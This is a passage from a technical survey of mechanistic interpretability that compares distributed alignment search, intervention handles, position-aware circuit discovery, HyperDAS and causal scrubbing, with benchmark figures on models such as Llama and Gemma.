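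On hierarchical equality, assigning variables to subspaces learned by DAS gave much higher accuracy than assigning them to sets of neurons. In the first hidden layer of a trained network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 88, 97 and 100 per cent for both equalities together, at intervention sizes of 1, 2 and 8. A search over blocks of neighbouring neurons reached only 60 per cent, where guessing gives about 50. The neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73 per cent, so the block search had missed better sets of neurons. In the ninth layer of a BERT model, DAS reached 96, 99 and 100 per cent on the two variables of the word-relation task, at sizes of 64, 128 and 256, while the closest neuron alignment reached 51 per cent. All these figures are for the data used to fit the rotations, and the DAS figures are the best of three runs.

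The algorithm doesn't determine how large the subspace should be. A true-or-false variable could fit in a single direction, but a network may spread it over many. Swapping a subspace that is too small leaves part of the variable behind, while swapping one that is too large can carry other information along with it. A subspace that fills the whole vector doesn't separate the variable from anything else in it. Researchers usually repeat the search at several sizes, which Laird describes as arduous for large representations. A later version, Boundless DAS, learns the size together with the rotation.

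### How the units compare on a benchmark

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, compares these units on the same models and tasks. One task is a multiple-choice question about an object's colour. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option and then outputs its letter. To distinguish the position variable from the letter variable, some source questions differ from the base question in both the answer's position and the option letters. If the source's answer is its third option, swapping in the source's position should make the model output the letter of the base question's third option. Swapping in the source's letter should make it output that letter instead.

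Another task, RAVEL, concerns facts about cities. Swapping a city's country should change the model's answer about its country but not about its continent. The answer should change in half of the tests and stay the same in the other half, so a method can't score well just by disrupting the model.

Mueller and colleagues excluded examples that the model answered wrongly, then tested five options. The simplest was to swap the whole vector. For three others, they trained an on/off mask to select which neurons, which SAE features or which principal components to swap. Principal components are new axes ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The fifth was DAS. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each figure is an average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

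| Unit | Answer position | Answer letter | City's continent | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |
| Masked neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| Masked principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| Masked SAE features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
| DAS subspace | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |

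At the best layer, every unit locates the answer letter almost perfectly, even the whole vector. The answer's position is harder to locate, and DAS does clearly better than the other methods there. But only DAS fits its directions to the algorithm, so its lead reflects this extra supervision as well as the choice of unit. Comparing the three masked options (neurons, principal components and SAE features) is fairer, since they all use the algorithm only to select coordinates. Neurons generally do best of the three, so changing the axes doesn't help unless the new axes suit the variable. Mueller and colleagues describe SAE features as the worst option apart from the whole vector, but in their results these features average slightly higher than principal components on every city variable.

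The benchmark also tests whole heads, using indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. It assigns two variables within the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. One variable records which name occurs twice, and the other records its position. Each assignment is judged by its squared error in predicting the difference between the model's scores for the two names. The best division into whole heads gave three heads to the position and one to the name, with errors of 2.45 for the position and 2.82 for the name. Selecting neurons within the heads with a mask reduced these errors to 2.22 and 2.35, and DAS reduced them to 2.20 and 2.08. Whole heads therefore separate the two variables roughly, and smaller units separate them better, with the larger improvement for the name.

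Later entries improved on DAS. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team added a small non-linear network to DAS training. On Llama, this raised the average score for a city's continent from 75 to 83 per cent and for its country from 58 to 70. The team used the extra network only during training, so the gain is only weak evidence that Llama stores these facts non-linearly. Replacing the network with a single non-linear function worked about as well. Arad and colleagues warn that such a method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

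*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into regions, each with its own local directions. On the multiple-choice and city tasks, this approach consistently beat the unsupervised methods and was often competitive with the supervised ones.

### Adding months in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Their algorithm has variables for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. For example, they might copy the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If this works, the model answers "December", two months after October.

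They searched the 4,096-dimensional residual stream at the last token, trying subspaces of up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for times of day and ordinary addition. The largest size usually scored best, so they report results for 8 and 16 dimensions. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swaps of the starting point or the amount to add succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on the months, weekdays and hours tasks. Just after the MLP, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points. After this layer, the score for the result reached 100 per cent, so the model appears to combine its two inputs here.

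Swaps between tasks showed that the result subspace holds a number rather than a month. Feucht and colleagues copied activations from "six months after August" into ordinary sums, using the subspaces of both tasks together. The model then tended to output 14, which is 6 + 8, and never a month. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Questions with the same answer could give different numbers, such as 3 and 15 for March, and later layers turn the sum into a month.

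"Resulting month" is still a valid high-level variable, because 2, 14 and 26 all lead to February and merging them doesn't affect the answer to a month question. But this coarser variable hides the fact that when the model answered incorrectly, it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month. For wrongly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", swapping activations from these questions into ordinary addition problems produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63 per cent of the time.

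Inside the subspace, the numbers lie on several circles with different periods, including 2, 5 and 10, rather than along a straight line. One circle represents whether the sum is odd or even, and another represents its last digit. Each circle needs two directions, which is one reason a single direction isn't enough. The linear hypothesis concerns which directions hold a variable and leaves open how its values are arranged within them. In the layer 18 MLP, however, single neurons were useful units. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 of them, about 0.2 per cent of the total, in separate clusters for the different periods.

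### Knowing what to swap without knowing how to read it

The swaps in the month experiments didn't need a value map. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses the term "intervention handle" for a specification of which parts of the network to change and how to change them. With a handle, a researcher can carry "February" from one run to another without knowing which activations mean "February". A handle may be enough to change a model's answer, but monitoring what the model has computed also requires the value map.

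PLOT finds handles without learning a rotation. For each high-level variable and each candidate location, it records how a swap changes the output. It then matches variables to locations with similar effects using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for pairing two collections at the lowest total cost. When the chosen locations lie in the same activation vector, the handle combines them as

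$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \lambda \sum_j w_j\, Q_j Q_j^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

where the columns of $Q_j$ are the directions at location $j$, the weights $w_j$ add up to one, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Chang and colleagues choose the strength and the number of locations by testing handles on a separate set of examples.

On the multiple-choice task with Google's Gemma-2-2B, handles built from principal components came within 3.5 percentage points of DAS's accuracy. Using PLOT to decide where to run DAS kept accuracy close to that of a full search and was about 20 times faster.

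This kind of handle differs from a value map even more than an ordinary swap does. Unless $\lambda w_j$ equals one, it moves the activations at location $j$ only part of the way to their source values, or past them. No input may produce the resulting activations, in which case a value map built from real runs has no entry for them. Chang and colleagues therefore treat a high score as support for the match on the pairs they tested, and say it doesn't by itself establish a constructive abstraction.

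## How is a variable located when its token position varies between inputs?

The handmade networks take four objects in four fixed slots. A language model takes text of any length, with separate activations at every token, so its cells have to name a token position too. Consider two prompts for indirect object identification, counting each word and punctuation mark as one token:

- "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to"
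- "After the long meeting, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to"

In the first prompt, position 9 is the second "John", the first token where the model can detect that a name is repeated. In the second prompt, position 9 is "went", and the name isn't repeated until five tokens later, so nothing at "went" can encode which name is repeated.

Suppose we assign the variable "repeated name" to position 9 and swap from the second prompt into the first. This overwrites the vector for "John" with the vector for "went". The swap will probably fail, but that isn't evidence against the model storing the repeated name at its second mention. Counting from the end works for this pair because the second "John" is fifth from last in both prompts, but it would fail if the object in one prompt were the longer phrase "a bottle of milk".

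### Index, role or selector

The simplest way to locate the variable is by a fixed token index, which requires prompts that line up token by token. Researchers often build their data to guarantee this. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), for example, each altered prompt has as many tokens as the original, so that activations can be meaningfully replaced position by position.

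A second option is to define the position by its role, such as "the last token of the city's name" or "the second mention of the name". Wang and colleagues used five such roles in their circuit for GPT-2 small: the name the model should output, the first mention of the repeated name, the token after that mention, the second mention of the repeated name, and the end of the prompt.

The position can also come from a learned selector, a separate model that takes each input and picks the tokens to swap.

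*MIB* lets entrants attach a variable to a vector selected separately for each input. The paper predicts that alignments "will not be static, even in the simplest cases", because the correct option in a multiple-choice question moves when the question gets longer. The benchmark's own baselines try only a few hand-picked locations, such as the last token and the letter of the correct option, and keep the best one at each layer.

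### Turning a moving position back into a fixed cell

An alignment uses the same partition for all inputs, so it cannot account for a token position that varies. Sutter and colleagues state explicitly that DAS takes a partition as given and never changes it. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and let $p_r(x)$ be the position of role $r$ in text $x$. A cell defined by role $r$ contains $h_{\ell,\,p_r(x)}$, which is a different variable for different texts.

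One way out is to use a single template, so that $p_r(x)$ is the same number for every input. The cell is then an ordinary fixed set, but the result only covers that template. The other way is to re-index the network before choosing any cells, with one variable per layer and role:

$$g_{\ell,r}(x) = h_{\ell,\,p_r(x)}(x)$$

After re-indexing, "the second mention, after layer 8" is the same variable in both prompts about Mary and John, and tokens without a role go into the unmapped cell. Re-indexing loses no information as long as the input tokens are among the network's variables, because anyone with the text can work out which role each position had and put the vectors back. It is therefore a translation like the rotations used by DAS, except that it rearranges whole vectors in a way that depends on the text.

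Tokens in real text don't always match roles one to one. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies DAS to matching sentence templates in several languages. In French, "que" and "il" contract to "qu'il", which can be a single token with two roles. Two cells would then share a vector, but the cells of a partition can't overlap, so the experimenters tested both interventions at the shared token. They dropped the verb position for German and Dutch, which put the embedded verb at the end of the clause. When a role covered several tokens, they pooled the vectors into one.

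### Position-aware circuit discovery

The most systematic form of re-indexing comes from circuit discovery, which searches a network for a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. Automatic methods estimate how much the output would change if a connection took its value from another input. They usually add up that connection's scores over all positions and keep or drop it at every position.

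Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two faults in combining a connection's scores across positions. A connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can score near zero, and one with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. To measure the effect on rankings, they ranked the connections of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification using different methods of combining positions. Changing the method replaced about 17 per cent of the top 1 per cent of connections in each comparison, while changing only the data sample replaced about 4 per cent.

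Their remedy for prompts of different lengths is a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt must contain. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" fills the subject span, and in another prompt "Black Plague" fills it. They build an abstract graph with one position per span. The score of an abstract connection $e$ is

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

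where $D$ is the dataset, $f_x(e)$ is the set of real connections in prompt $x$ that run between the two spans, and $g_x$ is the score of each. To test a circuit, they expand every abstract connection back into the real ones.

Position-aware circuits were much smaller than ordinary circuits but matched the model's answers equally well. On a year-completion task, where all prompts have the same length and need no schema, they were smaller by several orders of magnitude.

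Choosing the spans is a guess about the network. Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the schemas. On the years task, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span, while the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two. When they also gave Claude information about which tokens most affected the target model's output, it made the same split as the humans, and the resulting circuits were about as good as those from human schemas.

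A schema's spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, because information in these models only flows from left to right. So a schema with separate spans for the name the model should output and the first mention of the repeated name can't cover both "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" when John is the giver.

The effect of ignoring position seems to vary with the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still makes one decision per connection for all positions, and a check in five models showed that 7 to 13 per cent of the total score cancelled out.

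### Swapping between different positions

When cells are defined by role, the base and source positions can differ. In the example about Mary and John, the swap takes a vector from position 14 and inserts it at position 9. GPT-2 adds a position embedding to each token's vector at the start, so swapping the whole vector may also transfer the embedding for position 14. Swapping only a subspace can avoid this if the model keeps the position information in directions outside that subspace.

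A mismatch can also be useful, because it separates the information a vector carries about its own word from the information it carries about order. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* to study how Llama-3-70B-Instruct follows simple stories. Suppose Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes hers contains. They hypothesize that the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second, stores the character and container labels at the drink's token, and then uses the labels of the character and container in the question to look up the right drink.

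The source input is the same story with its two sentences in reverse order. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at "coffee" in the source, where it is the first drink, to "coffee" in the base, where it is the second. They did the same for "beer". If the vectors carried only the words, the answer would still be "coffee". In layers 33 to 38 it changed to "beer", as the hypothesis predicts, because the question is still about the second drink and the label "second" is now attached to "beer". Matching the drinks by position would not have tested the hypothesis, since exchanging the words alone would also have produced "beer".

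In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) had already found that the vectors for two entities can be swapped without changing which attribute the model assigns to each. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test that avoids the mismatch by having no single source input. The experimenters take the vector at the entity named in the question, subtract the average vector for "first pair", and add the average for "second pair". They compute the averages on half of the entities and test on the other half.

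### Variables whose values are positions

The labels in these stories work like pointers in a computer program, in that each one stores the location of a value. Prakash and colleagues tested this at the last token of the prompt, using a source story with new drinks whose answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they copied the last token's vector from the source story into the base story in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the base story and the answer to neither prompt. After layer 56, the same swap made the model answer "tea". The last token therefore holds "the first drink" in some layers and the drink itself in later ones, so identifying a variable requires specifying the layer as well as the token's role.

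These stories have only two characters. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 pairs and found that a pointer to a position explains only part of how models retrieve the answer. A short version of their base input is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" In the source, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They copy the last token's vector from the source run into the base run. If the vector holds the number of the pair, the model should answer "jam", from the base's second pair, because Ann is in the second pair of the source. If it holds the name in the question, the answer should be "ale", which Ann loves in the base. If it points to the source answer's own token, the answer should be "pie".

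In Gemma-2-2B, the pair number determined the answer near the start and end of a 20-pair list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour. The remaining answers were partly near misses and partly determined by the other two variables. A causal model that used only the pair number predicted the network's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match. Giving every pair the same probability scored higher, at 0.50. Combining all three variables, with a pair number that becomes less precise towards the middle of the list, raised the similarity to 0.95. An experimenter who tested only short lists could easily have accepted the algorithm that uses the pair number alone.

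Swapping a pointer can also fail when the right cell is chosen, because the base input may not contain what the pointer refers to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source answer to "cod", which didn't appear in the base, and swapping the pointer did not produce "cod". The same swap one layer later, after the model had fetched the answer, did produce it.

### When the information has moved on

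Choosing a token by its role in the input may locate a variable correctly at one layer but not a few layers later. In the month questions that Feucht and colleagues studied, the number of months to add reaches the last token at layer 15. After that layer, a swap at the number's own token doesn't change the copy at the last token.

Prakash and colleagues found a harder case when they added a sentence stating whether one character could see the other. Swapping the vectors of that sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, while swapping those of the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Neither swap worked in the layers between, where a search that tried one place at a time would have missed the variable. Swapping both places together worked at every layer from 10 onwards, so the cell has to include both places in those middle layers. The researchers think the model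 keeps one copy of a label at the sentence and another at the later tokens and compares the two, so replacing only one copy leaves a mismatch.

### HyperDAS

Searching over tokens by hand becomes laborious when a variable moves or occupies several places. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second transformer to do it. HyperDAS receives a description such as "the country of a city" and has access to the target model's activations on both the base and source inputs. It works in four steps:

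1. It turns the description and the activations into a single vector that represents the concept.
2. It uses this vector to score every pairing of a base token with a source token, along with the option of leaving the base token alone.
3. It computes a subspace for the concept by adjusting a learned set of directions.
4. It swaps that subspace between the paired tokens.

For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", the method should pair "nna", the last token of "Vienna", with "Paris", and the model should then answer "France". During training, the pairings are weighted blends, which allows gradient descent. At test time, Sun and colleagues force each token to pair with at most one other.

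HyperDAS was tested on RAVEL with Llama-3-8B. The score averages the success rates for changing the intended attribute and for leaving other attributes unchanged. The baseline is a version of DAS that always intervenes at the last token of the entity's name. In the table, "free" means HyperDAS may treat base and source inputs differently, and "symmetric" means it must treat them alike.

| Type of entity | Fixed token | HyperDAS, free | HyperDAS, symmetric |
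|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 67 | 82 | 84 |
| Nobel laureates | 75 | 75 | 74 |
| Occupations | 69 | 75 | 68 |
| Physical objects | 91 | 95 | 96 |
| Verbs | 77 | 96 | 63 |
| Average | 76 | 85 | 77 |

The free version's lead is largest for cities and verbs. Part of that lead may come from swapping more of the network, since HyperDAS selected several tokens 53 per cent of the time and the baseline always used one. The symmetry requirement lowers scores only slightly for three of the five types, but it removes most of the average gain. When Sun and colleagues trained one symmetric selector on all five types, it scored 55, barely above the 50 that a method would get by never changing anything.

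A variable's location in a prompt shouldn't depend on whether the experimenter reads from the prompt or writes to it, but the free version of HyperDAS broke this symmetry. For cities with three-token names, it read from the last token of the name in at least 95 per cent of source prompts but favoured the second-to-last token for writing to the base. Even the symmetric version selects tokens after examining both inputs, so its choice for one prompt can change with the other prompt in the pair. Re-indexing can't turn such a choice into a fixed cell, because a cell is part of the network and can't depend on which runs are paired. HyperDAS is therefore better described as a method for finding places to intervene than as a method for locating variables.

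The selector's choices also varied by layer. Around layer 15 it mostly wrote to the entity's name, as earlier work would suggest. At layer 29 it often chose punctuation in JSON prompts, such as an opening brace, where the model was not previously known to store attributes. The information may have moved there, or the selector may have found a position where writing pushes the output in the right direction.

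### A selector can do part of the algorithm's work

Sun and colleagues worried that HyperDAS might add information to the model instead of finding what was already there, and they describe a case where it did. The base prompt asks for Vienna's country, and the instruction is to swap the city's latitude, so the answer should stay "Austria". HyperDAS could detect that the prompt and the instruction concerned different attributes, and it learned to make no swap in such cases. It therefore got a perfect score for leaving other attributes unchanged without finding a subspace that separates latitude from country. Sun and colleagues fixed this by hiding the part of the base prompt that names the attribute from HyperDAS.

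Blended pairings also caused problems. Three versions of HyperDAS were trained with different penalties on pairing one source token with many base tokens. All three scored about 94 per cent when blends were allowed, but two failed when each token could have only one partner. One of those two had been mixing the vectors of all the source tokens, which Sun and colleagues consider closer to steering the model than to interpreting it.

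A rule written by hand can have the same fault. Suppose we assign the last variable of the indirect object identification algorithm, the remaining name, to "the token of the name that occurs only once", before the first layer. If the base is our shorter prompt and the source is a prompt in which Paul gives a drink to Anna, the swap replaces "Mary" with "Anna" in the input. The model then answers "Anna", as the algorithm predicts. A model that does the task well will pass nearly every such test, unless the new name is already in the base prompt. But the network hasn't compared any names before the first layer. The rule for choosing the token found the name that wasn't repeated, which is the computation that the test was supposed to locate in the network.

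The location "letter of the correct option" in the multiple-choice task has the same risk, since finding it requires knowing the answer. "The last token" avoids this risk because anyone can find it without solving any part of the task. Even a fixed index can have the problem if the prompts share a template. If the first name is the answer in every prompt, "position 1" picks out the same token as the rule that solves the task.

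## What happens to the parts an alignment leaves unmapped?

Most of a trained network lies outside any alignment map. Feucht and colleagues assigned the starting month to a few directions of one activation vector in Llama, which left nearly everything else in the model in the unmapped cell. A passed test still constrains these unmapped parts, but how much depends on what the researcher left out and what those parts were doing during the swaps.

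### Leaving out neurons and leaving out variables

Geiger and colleagues require every high-level variable to have a non-empty cell. A researcher who can't find parts of the network to map to a variable therefore has to remove it from the algorithm, and then tests a weaker claim.

For hierarchical equality, removing $Y_2$ leaves

$$Y_1 = [X_1 = X_2], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = [X_3 = X_4]]$$

This algorithm compares the second pair only inside the rule for the answer, and a network may carry out that rule in any way. A network that passes every test for the larger algorithm also passes every test for this one. Swapping $Y_1$ doesn't change $Y_2$, so both algorithms predict the same answers, and the old cell for $Y_2$ joins the unmapped cell.

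An alignment can succeed for one variable even when it can't be extended to another. Suppose a network has one neuron for $Y_1$, whether the first pair matches, followed by 18 neurons, one for each combination of that bit with the two objects in the second pair. Exactly one of the 18 is on in a normal run, and the network answers "yes" if any of a particular nine is on. The 18 neurons act as a lookup table. Every swap of $Y_1$ succeeds, but no set of the 18 neurons can serve as a cell for $Y_2$, whether the second pair matches.

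One of the nine neurons, the one for "first pair matches, then square, square", shows why. If it is on in the base and the source has an unequal second pair, the algorithm predicts "no". The swap has to turn the neuron off, so the neuron must belong to the cell. But if the base's first pair doesn't match and the neuron is on in the source, the swap turns it on and the network answers "yes". The algorithm predicts "no" in this case, because $Y_1$ is false and $Y_2$ is true.

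*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports that, in layer 7 of the BERT model, an algorithm with only the relation between the two words scored 91 per cent at the largest subspace size. Adding a variable for whether the sentences contain a "not" lowered the score to 67 per cent.

In one comparison on hierarchical equality, however, aligning both equalities in the first layer of the 16-neuron network scored 100 per cent, while aligning the left equality alone scored only 90. A rotation that works for both must also work for the left one, so the lower score comes from the search failing to find such a rotation, not from the network.

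If we remove $Y_1$ as well, the algorithm has only inputs and an answer. Every internal neuron is then unmapped, and the test needs only 81 ordinary runs. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about LIME, which explains a network by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs near a given input. LIME compares only the outputs of the two models, even though the simple model may have a rich internal structure.

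### What the definition asks of unmapped neurons

Treating the intervention map $\omega$ as undefined for changes to the unmapped cell fits how Geiger and colleagues run their tests, but it isn't what their equation for $\omega$ implies. Write $x$ for a setting of some network variables and $y$ for a setting of some high-level variables. Then $\omega(x) = y$ exactly when

$$\tau\big(\{\text{network states that include } x\}\big) = \{\text{algorithm states that include } y\}$$

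Suppose $x$ sets a single unmapped neuron. The network states that include $x$ cover every combination of values in the mapped cells, and the state map $\tau$ ignores the unmapped cell, so the left side of the equation is the set of all algorithm states. The right side is the same set when $y$ is empty, so the equation pairs $x$ with doing nothing to the algorithm. Under a literal reading, an exact match requires that setting an unmapped neuron to any value leaves every high-level variable unchanged.

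Hardly any useful network could meet this requirement. In the handmade network for hierarchical equality, the second hidden layer is unmapped. When both pairs match, all eight of its neurons are zero and the answer is "yes". Setting the neuron that holds $\max(0, a-b)$ to 1 makes $O_{\text{no}}$ equal to 1, which changes the answer to "no". The input reaches the output neurons only through this layer, so an output that didn't depend on the layer couldn't depend on the input either. Only neurons that don't influence the mapped cells could stay unmapped, such as the third neuron in the network for adding three numbers, which has zero weight in the output.

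Geiger and colleagues use a looser rule when they test this network in the same paper. They count only the inputs and the swaps of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, none of which sets an unmapped neuron.

The network that computes the larger of two numbers also needs the looser rule. The alignment leaves its third neuron, which holds the sum of the inputs, unmapped. If both inputs are 1, that neuron is 2 and the output is 1, but setting the neuron to 0 changes the output to 0. On the literal reading, even this first step of the simplification would fail.

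Other parts of the text don't settle the matter. A remark on marginalisation, the step that removes unmapped variables, supports the literal reading with a guarantee of "perfect insensitivity" to what has been ignored. A footnote makes the equation false whenever $\tau$ is undefined for one of the states involved. In the handmade network, the value maps are undefined for most activations, so the footnote would exclude even an ordinary run, which fixes only the input neurons. The list of tested interventions is therefore the better guide to the intended reading.

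Beckers and Halpern had already encountered this problem with an equation of the same form. In one of their examples, the detailed model has variables for an object's velocity, height and mass, and the coarse model has variables for its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every pair of energies possible, so the equation matches this intervention with doing nothing to the coarse model, even though changing the mass changes both energies. They therefore excluded interventions on the mass alone from the permitted set.

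In another of their examples, the coarse model counts the black pixels in a grid's upper half and, separately, in its left half. An intervention may set the pixels in the bottom right quarter to anything without affecting either count, because those pixels are in neither half.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* gives a definition that starts from the algorithm and maps each question about it, such as what happens to $Z$ when we set $Y_1$, to one question about the network. We therefore don't have to say what a change to an unmapped neuron means unless a question about the algorithm maps to one that involves that change.

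Under the looser reading, later layers may transform a swapped value in any way, as long as the end result agrees with the algorithm's rule. They may also bring in information from other inputs if the algorithm uses it there. But information about a mapped variable must not affect the answer by a route that avoids the variable's cell.

### Running, freezing and resampling

During a swap, the researcher can treat the unmapped parts in three ways:

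- **Run them normally.** Each unmapped part computes its value by its own rule, from whatever it now receives. This is the usual choice in causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues specify that the rest of the network "operates as usual".
- **Freeze them.** They keep the values they had on the base input, even if the swap would have changed them.
- **Resample them.** They take the values they have on some other input, usually a random one. Causal scrubbing does this to the parts that its hypothesis treats as unimportant.

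Letting an unmapped part run differs from freezing it at its base value only if the part comes after the swap. When distributed alignment search swaps a few directions of a vector, the other directions of that vector keep their base values either way, because they depend on earlier layers, which the swap doesn't affect.

Freezing everything after the swap would be pointless. In the handmade network, it would hold the second hidden layer at its base values, so no swap could change the answer. Resampling that layer would replace the answer with that of an unrelated input. A researcher who wants to freeze or resample unmapped parts must therefore decide which of them carry the swap's effect to the output. An alignment map doesn't show this, because it puts all the unmapped parts in the same cell.

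In path patching, a method for testing individual connections, the researcher chooses a sender, a receiver and the components to freeze. They compute the receiver's value using the sender's value from the source input and the frozen components' values from the base input, then insert the result into a run on the base input.

### A backup path outside the map

The choice between these treatments can change the verdict. Take a network that only has to report whether two objects match, and let $x$ be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, "match", and copies it to the output. We assign this variable to a neuron $m$ and leave a second neuron $b$ unmapped. Here are two ways to build such a network:

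$$\text{Duplicate:}\quad m = x, \quad b = x, \quad O = \max(m, b)$$

$$\text{Stand-in:}\quad m = x, \quad b = \max(0,\ x - m), \quad O = m + b$$

Both give the right answer on every input. In the first, $b$ is a permanent second copy. In the second, $b$ also reads the input but stays at zero unless something suppresses $m$.

If the base is a matching pair and the source is a pair that doesn't match, the swap sets $m$ to 0, and the algorithm predicts an output of 0.

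| Treatment of $b$ | Duplicate | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Run normally | $b$ = 1, output 1: fails | $b$ = 1, output 1: fails |
| Freeze at the base value | $b$ = 1, output 1: fails | $b$ = 0, output 0: passes |
| Resample | Passes only if the random pair doesn't match | $b$ = 0, output 0: passes |
| Add $b$ to the cell and swap both | $b$ = 0, output 0: passes | $b$ = 0, output 0: passes |

When $b$ runs normally, both networks pass on the other three combinations of base and source, so each network scores 75 per cent. Freezing or resampling $b$ raises the stand-in network's score to 100 per cent. Setting $b$ to zero, another common way to disable a component, would raise both networks' scores to 100 per cent and hide the duplicate.

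By the definition of constructive abstraction, $m$ alone is correctly judged to fail, because the network doesn't respond to a change in $m$ as the algorithm responds to a change in "match". The frozen result for the stand-in network is also true, but it answers a different question. On ordinary inputs $b$ is always zero, so $m$ produces every answer the network normally gives. The last row of the table indicates that the algorithm was right and that the mapping can be repaired by enlarging the cell.

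Marginalisation doesn't remove the backup's effect either. Marginalising $b$ out of the duplicate network leaves the rule $O = \max(m, x)$, so the input affects the output directly as well as through $m$, which it doesn't do in the algorithm.

Mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a chosen component, can miss this link if the researcher tests only one direction. Geiger and colleagues define the indirect effect as the part of the change in output that disappears when the component is held at its old value. In the duplicate network, if the input goes from matching to not matching while $m$ is held at 1, the output stays at 1, so the whole effect disappears and $m$ seems to carry all of it. If the input instead goes from not matching to matching while $m$ is held at 0, the output still rises to 1, so $m$ seems to carry none of the effect.

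### When a partial alignment is enough

A researcher often needs to find only one variable. To monitor whether the network has detected a match, they can read $m$ in either of the two networks above and will be right on every ordinary input. But if they want to change the answer by editing $m$, they will fail whenever the backup takes over.

Researchers sometimes want to know about only one effect. For example, CEBaB, a benchmark built on restaurant reviews, includes the question of how food quality affects the star rating a network predicts from a review. Geiger and colleagues describe the answer as a causal model with two variables, food quality and predicted rating, after marginalising everything else.

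A claim about one variable can also fail, so it has content. *Finding Alignments* tested an algorithm for hierarchical equality whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object. In the first layer of the 16-neuron network, this algorithm scored between 50 and 52 per cent, which is about chance, while the left equality scored between 85 and 90 per cent.

Readers can judge the scope of a partial result most easily when the researcher states the reduced algorithm, the cell, the inputs and how everything else was treated. For the handmade network, the statement might be: "On inputs made from these three shapes, with all other neurons running normally, swapping $H_1$ to $H_4$ changes the answer exactly as swapping 'first pair equal' does in an algorithm that computes the answer from that variable and the last two objects." This result does not show whether the network compares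 the last two objects as a separate step.

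## How does causal scrubbing match a hypothesis to a subgraph?

In causal scrubbing, leaving a part of the network out of the hypothesis means claiming that the behaviour doesn't depend on any information that part carries. The test checks this claim by resampling the part. It also resamples the parts the hypothesis includes, within limits the hypothesis sets. Leaving a neuron out of an alignment map commits the researcher to very little, because the neuron usually keeps running as normal during a swap.

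Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in a 2022 post, *Causal Scrubbing*. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as the two popular ways to check causal claims about a network.

### Two graphs and a correspondence

Causal scrubbing sets out to explain an average. The researcher chooses a dataset and a function $f$ that gives a number for each input. This is usually the model's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is, so each input includes the correct label. A hypothesis about how the network achieves its average loss is a triple:

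$$h = (G, I, c)$$

$G$ is a graph of the computation, including the loss calculation. Its nodes are computations, and its edges show which results feed into which. $G$ must give the same value as $f$ on every input. $I$ is the interpretation graph, whose nodes are features that a person can understand. The correspondence $c$ maps each node of $I$ to a node of $G$.

In Redwood Research's main example, an input consists of three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and a true-or-false label $y$. Three nodes of $G$, called $A$, $B$ and $C$, each read all three numbers. Node $D$ reads $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the output node computes the loss from $D$ and the label. The interpretation graph contains

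$$A' = [z_1 > 3], \qquad B' = [z_2 > 3], \qquad D' = A' \text{ or } B'$$

and an output that depends on $D'$ and $y$. The correspondence sends $A'$ to $A$, $B'$ to $B$ and $D'$ to $D$. It sends nothing to $C$.

The correspondence must be an injective graph homomorphism. "Injective" means that no two nodes of $I$ go to the same node of $G$. "Homomorphism" means that it preserves edges:

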